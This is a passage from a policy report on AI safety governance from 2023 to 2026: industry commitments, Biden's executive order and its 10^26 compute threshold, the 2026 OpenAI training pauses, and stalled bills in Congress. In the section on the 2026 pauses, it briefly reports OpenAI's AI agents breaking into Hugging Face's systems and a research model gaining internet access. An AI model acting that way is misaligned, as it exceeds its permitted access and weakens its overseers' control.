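- give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
- develop and deploy advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change

The testing and watermarking promises are voluntary versions of two of the letter's requests. The last commitment is a promise to build more AI, so it is not a restraint.

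The commitments were also limited in scope. They originally applied only to models "overall more powerful than any currently released models, including GPT-4", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They therefore covered the systems that the letter had asked companies not to train, but not the models already in use. When eight more companies signed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the best one each company had already produced. Apple became the sixteenth company to sign in July 2024.

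The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. Nobody undid them when the government later revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. But the White House had not set up any way to monitor them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its stated aims were to advance safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and academics, and support the use of AI to address society's biggest problems (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

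In the autumn of 2023 the Frontier Model Forum appointed its first executive director, Chris Meserole, from the Brookings Institution, and announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety researchers. The money came from the four companies and from philanthropists, including Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute. The fund would mainly support new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities, according to *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

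The fund was small for the industry, at roughly one ten-thousandth of private AI investment in 2022. The forum called it an important part of keeping its members' promise to help outsiders find and report flaws. Research grants help outsiders study models, but they do not replace a channel through which anyone can report a flaw and expect a response. Because the money is private, it does not count towards the letter's request for public funding.

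### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave each of the 16 companies a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The team used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

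The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. The commitments were written mainly for large developers of frontier models, such as the forum's members, and some of the other signers hardly develop models, so the gap does not show that membership improved anyone's behaviour.

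The results for individual promises are more informative than the totals. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments, and only they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Eight companies scored zero for helping outsiders report flaws.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven of them got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The 17% figure must be right, because with three indicators, eleven zeros and no company with full marks, the average cannot be higher than about 21%.

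Watermarking scored highest, at 92%, but many companies got those points automatically because they had no models that produced sound or images. The eight companies that did have such models still averaged 84%.

A company could score low without breaking its word. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scoring was generous in other ways. All 16 companies got the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

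An earlier review, which Wang and colleagues describe, reached similar conclusions using a different method. For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. Heikkilä found progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, and less on sharing information and reporting. Neither review could establish how much the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI, for instance, had outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing.

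### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which went further than the previous round of promises. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Zhipu, and two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

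Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, give specific examples, and explain how the company chose the thresholds. It also had to describe what the company would do if a model reached one. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

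That is a promise to pause under certain conditions, and it comes closer to the letter's main request than anything else the companies signed in these years. But each company sets its own thresholds, decides for itself whether a model has reached one, and can revise its approach later as long as it explains the change in public. The companies also have to explain how outsiders take part in judging the risks "if at all", so a company could comply by reporting that outsiders take no part. And the promise doesn't cover what the other companies should do when one of them finds a danger, which was the central element of Alaga and Schuett's plan.

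Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before the French summit, so their scores cannot show who met the deadline. Publishing a framework on time was also only the easier part of the promise. The rest applies when a model reaches a threshold, a situation OpenAI faced in 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

The highest level of danger in OpenAI's safety framework is "Critical". According to Nolan, the company has pledged to pause development at that level until it has better controls. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, weeks after some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the company's latest models intended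 for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold but continued some work on Astra under stricter security.

In September OpenAI again halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

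These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a short time without waiting for its rivals. They also fit the pattern Aguirre criticised in 2024, when he wrote that even careful companies experimented until something was "manifestly dangerous" and only then considered a pause. The pauses lasted weeks, involved one company and came more than a year after the two-year window closed, so the request for a pause still scores 0. As of December 2026, restraint remains largely up to each company. OpenAI now favours joint action by the laboratories together with government measures to slow frontier development when necessary, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

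## The US executive order and its revocation

For a little over a year, the United States had a binding rule for developers of frontier models. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, four days after Sunak's speech at the Royal Society and three months after the first companies made their promises at the White House. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can only use powers that existing laws give the president, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

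### What developers had to report

The official text, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. Section 4.2, the most important part for the request list, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. The order defined these as general models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and were very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching those abilities.

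Each company had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and what the company had done to reduce the risks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run such tests, and it gave the government no power to stop a training run or a release based on what they reported. The section was therefore a form of tracking, much weaker than the licensing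 Altman had proposed to the Senate or the certification the Future of Life Institute wanted.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The institute had wanted cloud companies to check who their customers were, and these rules were similar but left out American customers.

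### The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold

The order set numerical thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own. A developer had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted as large if it sat in a single data centre, had fast internal connections, and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, so a cluster at the threshold would have contained about 100,000 H100s.

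A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second would take 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that made a model reportable. No cluster runs at its full theoretical speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of that speed, the same training run would take about 29 days. A cluster half as large would need about 58 days, so a developer could train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. Even at 40% of its theoretical speed, a cluster at the reporting threshold would reach the lower threshold for biological models in less than an hour.

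In 2023 the main threshold was about a hundred times the Center for AI Safety's estimate for PaLM, and a hundred times the worldwide cap that Miotti proposed for the British summit. Almost a year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security still thought that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Biden's officials had aimed the duty at the next generation of models, and it only required developers to report their training. The pause letter had similarly covered models beyond GPT-4, but it asked companies not to train them.

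### Orders to the government itself

Most of the order did not bind companies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies it as applying primarily to the government. Biden told NIST to write guidelines on safe development, which companies could follow or ignore. He also told the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats, the Treasury to report on how banks should handle AI's risks to cybersecurity, and the Department of Homeland Security to set up an advisory board.

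*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 150 separate requirements in the order, all placed on federal bodies. Even the reporting duty was formally an instruction to the Secretary of Commerce, who then had to impose it on companies. By its count, more than 50 federal bodies had the lead on at least one requirement. The largest topic was hiring people with AI skills into government, with 21 requirements. Safety standards and testing, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction together accounted for 23.

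The tight schedule helped. About 72% of the requirements had deadlines, nearly all within a year. The researchers had found that agencies were considerably more likely to carry out tasks from earlier orders on AI, or at least to leave public proof of doing so, when those tasks had deadlines. They also suggested that the schedule was tight because a new president might revoke the order.

The White House reported complete success at each stage. The Stanford team checked those reports against public evidence and could confirm only part of them:

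| Deadline | Requirements due that the White House reported as complete | Confirmed by Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 (71%) |

Of the other ten requirements at 90 days, Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) rated eight as in progress and found no conclusive evidence for two, both of which concerned AI in transport. These figures are best read as a minimum for what agencies did, because agencies sometimes had good reasons for keeping their work secret, for example when they assessed whether using AI in critical infrastructure could make it more vulnerable to failures and attacks. In July 2024 the White House (2024) announced that agencies had also completed every action due within 270 days. This was a strong record compared with earlier AI orders, and the Stanford team praised its speed and openness. But an agency could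 meet a deadline by publishing a plan or forming a task force, so a high completion rate does not show that frontier models became safer.

### The first reports and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and sent the survey without first issuing a formal regulation. Under the act, deliberately refusing to answer is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

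The companies' answers are not public. The act forbids officials to publish them unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence. The bureau later confirmed that it had collected information on the subjects listed in section 4.2, but it did not name the companies or describe any test result. The Stanford team rated this requirement as in progress, partly because the Commerce Department had given no details of its dealings with the companies. Nobody outside government can tell whether the reports revealed a danger or led officials to act on one.

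The bureau then tried to turn the single survey into a regular duty. Its proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order, and the public had until 11 October to comment. The rule would have worked in four steps:

1. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, each company would email the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months.
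2. The bureau would send the company questions about its training plans, security, model weights and red-team results.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter, and could stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

The six-month outlook was the most useful part for anyone worried about the next model, because officials would have learned of a large training run before it started. The bureau kept the order's main thresholds but proposed raising the minimum internal connection speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. It left biological models to a separate survey.

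The burden on industry would have been small. The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, and to require a total of 5,000 hours of work a year from them. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The bureau never finalized the rule. If it had done so soon after the comment period closed, the first notifications could have arrived on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order the rule depended on.

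### Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

Critics of the order objected that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, using a wartime procurement law to regulate the safety of a civilian technology because Congress had not passed a law on AI. Congress passed the act during the Korean War so that the government could get the steel, machines and weapons it needed. Its main provisions let the president give defence orders priority and lend money to factories. Consumer chatbots are not military supplies, and the government was not trying to buy them. The act's definition of national defence covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity", but does not mention consumer software.

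The defence starts from a different part of the act, Title VII. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration’s Invocation of the Defense Production Act for Mineral Production*, Title VII allows the government to assess the country's industrial base by obtaining information from private companies. Its broad wording lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and specifically includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security already used this power to survey other industries about their staff, supply chains, finances and research.

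The bureau also had to explain why the military needed answers to the survey's questions about AI safety tests. In its Federal Register notice, it said that makers of aircraft, tanks, sensors and security software were already building AI into their products. The government therefore needed to know whether suitable models would be available, whether they would behave reliably where a mistake could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

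The legal defence seems strong for the survey of January 2024, because the act describes that kind of request for information. It is weaker for a permanent duty to report every quarter, especially if officials had used the answers to press companies to delay a model. The notice was carefully worded, stating that the information would help the government decide on investments and other support for the defence industry. No court ruled on the question before the revocation made it moot.

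### The revocation and what survived

Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the reporting duty and removed the basis for the proposed rule. Three days later, he told officials to review what agencies had done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of removing barriers to AI. The government has also rescinded the memorandum that told agencies how to manage their own use of AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*.

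The order scores 0 on the request list at both dates, so any points from the United States have to come from something else. The score depends on what was in force on 30 May 2025, and the order had been revoked four months earlier. While in force, it would have earned the point for tracking, and arguably both points, since its duties covered models as well as clusters.

Testing of new models continued after the revocation because it was based on agreements with companies, not on the reporting duty. The US safety institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still evaluates models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces this work to the Biden administration. The Defense Production Act also remained available, so a president could have reinstated the reports without a new law.

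Biden probably could not have protected the duty by writing a better order. A later administration could have repealed even a final rule, though only through a slower process with public notice and comment. An act of Congress would have been much harder to undo.

### A voluntary system in 2026

The Trump administration resisted new safety rules for more than a year. On 2 June 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14409, which mainly concerns cybersecurity. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq calls the order "a notable departure" and attributes it to the arrival of new frontier models. Trump had held the order back in May over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

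The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist with cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure that need time to fix their systems.

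The 2023 order required companies above the threshold to report to the government, but not to hand over a model. Officials may get to use the model itself under the 2026 order, which could teach them more than a written report, but only if the developer agrees. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Three years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for almost exactly that kind of requirement.

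On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI in general. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined the first White House commitments in July 2023, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

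- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, similarly summed up the terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

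At first the accord had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force agreed some with the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
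| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The deadline is for hiring auditors, and as Stan points out, there is no date by which they must finish an audit. The commitment to a board meeting is even less firm. Companies "will aim" to hold it by the same deadline, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

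The accord is nevertheless closer to the pause letter's request for audits than the July 2023 commitments were. The commitments promised outside testing of models, while an auditor under the accord also examines whether the company's safeguards work. The accord falls short of the certification the Future of Life Institute wanted, because each company chooses its own auditor and can release a model regardless of what the auditor finds. Neither the accord nor the June order counts toward the score, because both came more than a year after the two-year window closed. Both also had more recent causes, and the accord's wording on models that break into other systems, for example, followed incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

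### Would the old threshold still work?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which contains the disclosure, is mainly about how companies could agree on limits to the pace of development. If Biden's order had stayed in force with its original threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its new models on the basis of their training compute.

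The day after Kaplan's article came out, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this was very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. If developers can build a leading model with less compute than regulators watch for, someone with a smaller, unmonitored cluster may be able to as well. According to the post, Anthropic had clarified that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the company's largest models may well have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>.

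This is a serious problem for a fixed threshold, but less so for the system Biden's officials designed, because the order told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly, and it could have lowered them as training methods improved. The reporting duty for clusters would also have covered companies that owned enough chips, whatever the size of each training run. Under the proposed rule, acquiring such a cluster would have been enough for the bureau to start asking about a company's models. A developer that rented its computing power could have avoided reporting more easily, because the data centre's owner might have been the one to report.

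Altman had foreseen this difficulty at the May 2023 hearing, when he said a test of abilities would be more accurate than a compute threshold. Kaplan's article discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It reflects better methods as well as more compute, but not what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning. The June 2026 order uses a test of abilities, so a small model can qualify if it is good enough at hacking. However, the test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

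## The US Congress: hearings and bills without a law

An act of Congress could have outlasted the change of president that ended Biden's order, but when the two-year window closed on 30 May 2025, no federal statute required developers of frontier models to do anything about catastrophic risk. Senators had held hearings, met more than 150 experts and written proposals that closely matched the requests made in 2023. No proposal on catastrophic risk had reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

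At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Durbin more or less predicted that Congress would be slow to pass a law on AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said that Congress was not designed to deal with rapid technological change, and that the Senate's job was to "slow things down" and not be swept along by public opinion. A week earlier, the full committee had approved four bills on the abuse of children on social media, a problem he said had gone without attention for almost two decades. Senator Blumenthal said at the same hearing that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to do better on AI.

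### The Blumenthal and Hawley framework

Several senators from both parties liked the idea of a new AI agency. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, the Republican Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among those who supported it at the May hearing. Hawley had expected the industry to capture any such agency, but he joined Blumenthal in proposing one on 8 September 2023.

Their outline, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)". To get a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risks, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting serious incidents. The body could have audited applicants. People harmed by AI could have sued, and companies could not have defended themselves with Section 230, the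 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Providers would also have had to watermark deepfakes or identify them by other technical means.

The outline at least partly addressed seven of the ten items on the request list, leaving out a pause, public money for safety research and an international body. The senators named GPT-4 as an example, so their outline also covered models already on the market, unlike Biden's order a few weeks later. They did not propose the strict liability that the Future of Life Institute wanted.

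The outline was also a compromise between its two sponsors. It included the agency Blumenthal wanted and the provisions for lawsuits Hawley wanted. It also set strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff, which addressed Hawley's concern about regulatory capture.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). No licensing bill followed in that time. The two senators had introduced a narrower bill in June to remove Section 230 protection from generative AI. In December Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas did.

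### Schumer's forums and the roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to prepare for AI legislation by working outside the usual committees. With Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, he held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed to the public and press, between September and December 2023. Altman, Musk, Gates and Mark Zuckerberg attended the opening session alongside union and civil rights leaders. Tegmark, whose institute had organised the pause letter, took part in the session on innovation, as did the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. One session was about safeguarding against AI risks, and the others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and national security.

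In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer said that over 70 senators had attended at least one forum and that participants "really didn't just make speeches". Meeting in private may have helped them speak more freely. But the Senate published only the participants' written statements, so there is no public transcript showing which senators favoured a licence or what they objected to.

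The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, as the four senators called themselves, published its 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. The introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios". The senators touched on most of the 2023 requests, but they mainly asked committees to think about them:

| Subject | What the roadmap asked committees to do |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Work out when it should be compulsory |
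| Liability | Consider whether new standards are needed |
| Provenance | Consider incentives for software and camera makers to supply information about where content came from |
| Tracking of computing power | Look into security mechanisms built into advanced chips |
| Disruption | Develop legislation on retraining workers |
| International body | Develop legislation to set up or join international research institutes |

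The roadmap, published a year after the extinction statement, proposed neither licensing nor a new agency. The senators asked committees to agree on a better definition of artificial general intelligence, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then base a policy on the results.

The roadmap's best-known number, $32 billion, was a target for total annual spending on non-defence AI, taken from an earlier national security commission. Schumer called it a "surge in emergency funding", but the emergency money was only meant to fill the gap between current spending and that target. Congress never approved the increase, which would have paid for chip research, robotics, new materials and government computer systems, among many other things. The roadmap also listed the US AI Safety Institute, but gave no amount for it. A quarter of $32 billion, the share that the Future of Life Institute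 wanted national AI laboratories to spend on safety, would have been $8 billion a year.

Schumer then handed the subject back to the committees, which he said "do the legislating", and hoped for laws by the end of the year. The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), judged comprehensive legislation unlikely in that Congress, and none passed.

### How far the bills got

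Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King made the most direct response to catastrophic risk. In April 2024 they proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models, to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. The oversight would have applied only to "the very largest and most advanced models", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office. The senators asked for public comments by 17 May but did not introduce a bill until 19 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended and all its unfinished bills expired.

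| Bill | Main provision | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (June 2023) | Let people sue over harm from generative AI | Cruz blocked a quick vote in December 2023 |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (November 2023) | Make companies certify that AI for certain sensitive uses met federal standards | Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024 |
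| Future of AI Innovation Act (April 2024) | Give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law | Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Create an office to review safeguards on frontier models | Introduced |

Congress did pass some provisions on AI. The defence act of December 2023 required the Pentagon to run a prize competition for technology that detects and watermarks AI-generated content, and to pay people who find flaws in AI models it uses. The next year's act stated that AI should not weaken the principle that humans must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a serious safeguard against one possible catastrophe, but like the prize competition, it concerns the government's own conduct. Neither act required developers to label content, test models or report dangers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act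 did bind private companies, but only on intimate images. Spending laws also provided small sums for the government's AI testing centre. This money can count towards research funding, but it created no duty for developers.

### Why the bills stalled

The working group wrote that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee" and asked the Senate's committees to cooperate. Blumenthal and Hawley ran a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee, while the bills on technical standards went through the Commerce Committee. A licensing law that also included a new agency, rights to sue and export controls would have needed the agreement of several committee chairs.

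There was also no agreement on whether a new agency was a good idea. In 2023, IBM's Montgomery had asked for rules on particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. By 2025 Cruz, who had become chair of the Commerce Committee, opposed even milder measures. He called official guidance on best practice "seemingly something out of Orwell" at a hearing on 8 May that year, transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

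More modest bills failed too, so disagreement over an agency can't be the whole explanation. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, told the same hearing that the committee had passed seven AI bills the previous year, on subjects such as technical standards, scholarships and small businesses. She said they "got stuck in the lame duck", the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress, and suggested that the committee's chairman had not been ready to negotiate. The 2024 election gave Republicans control of the Senate and the White House. Cruz described AI as a "sleeper issue" in that election and welcomed Trump's reversal of Biden's policies.

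Companies' resistance had become more open by then. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) reports that leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave pressed senators at the hearing for minimal regulation and maximum government support. But when Cantwell asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help set standards, three of the four witnesses said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Cruz had complained in his opening statement that many in the industry "foolishly" supported such measures.

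The argument about China appealed to both parties. Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and blamed European regulation for Europe's slower growth. Cantwell said she was "all for winning", though she thought common standards would help. Schumer had wanted the $32 billion to "secure America's dominance in AI". Competition with China can also justify controls, and Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed restricting exports of advanced models and chips to China. But it is harder to use that competition to justify a licence that might delay an American company's next model.

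### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

In his opening statement in May 2023, Altman told senators that government regulation would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Later in the hearing, he said an agency should be able to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards".

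Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. All four witnesses were executives of companies that built AI or supplied its infrastructure, and none was an independent critic like Marcus. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential". Altman spoke mainly about energy, data centres and American leadership, and said he was "very inspired" by Cruz's opening statement.

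Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous," according to an automatic transcript from Coconote. He had just asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

The question was loaded, because few people would defend a process described as heavy-handed. Altman could also have opposed approval for AI in general while favouring licences for a handful of the most capable models, as he had in 2023. But a licence that an agency can refuse is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not tell Cruz that he had once proposed one. He immediately returned to an earlier question. Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness* describes him as repeatedly rejecting specific calls for regulation.

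The policy analyst Peter Wildeford compared Altman's two positions and asked what had changed. thezvi quotes the comparison in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That is plausible, since senators asked him how to control AI in 2023 and how to build it faster in 2025. Whatever the reason, supporters of licensing had lost their most prominent witness from the industry.

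### The attempt to bar state laws

Cruz also told the May 2025 hearing that he would introduce a bill to "prevent needless state overregulation", and praised a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes. Two weeks later, on 22 May, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most of their own AI laws. Supporters argued that companies could not follow 50 different sets of rules. Opponents replied that Congress had no federal rules to replace the state laws.

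When the two-year window closed, the Senate had not yet decided on the moratorium on state AI regulation. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in moving to delete the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, and Cruz voted with the majority. The vote left states free to regulate AI but added nothing to federal law.

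California came closest to passing the kind of law called for in the 2023 warnings. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of models costing over $100 million to train write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. Exactly a year later, four months after this report's cutoff of 30 May 2025, he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 942, a lesser-known California law from September 2024, matches one request in the warnings because it requires large generative AI services to mark synthetic content. Its duties had not started by the cutoff, so it earns one point for provenance as of that date.

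### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, though it now has many more bills before it. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of proposals to regulate or promote the AI industry by September.

In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal evaluation before release. A company that skipped the evaluation would pay $1 million for every day its model was in use, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order.

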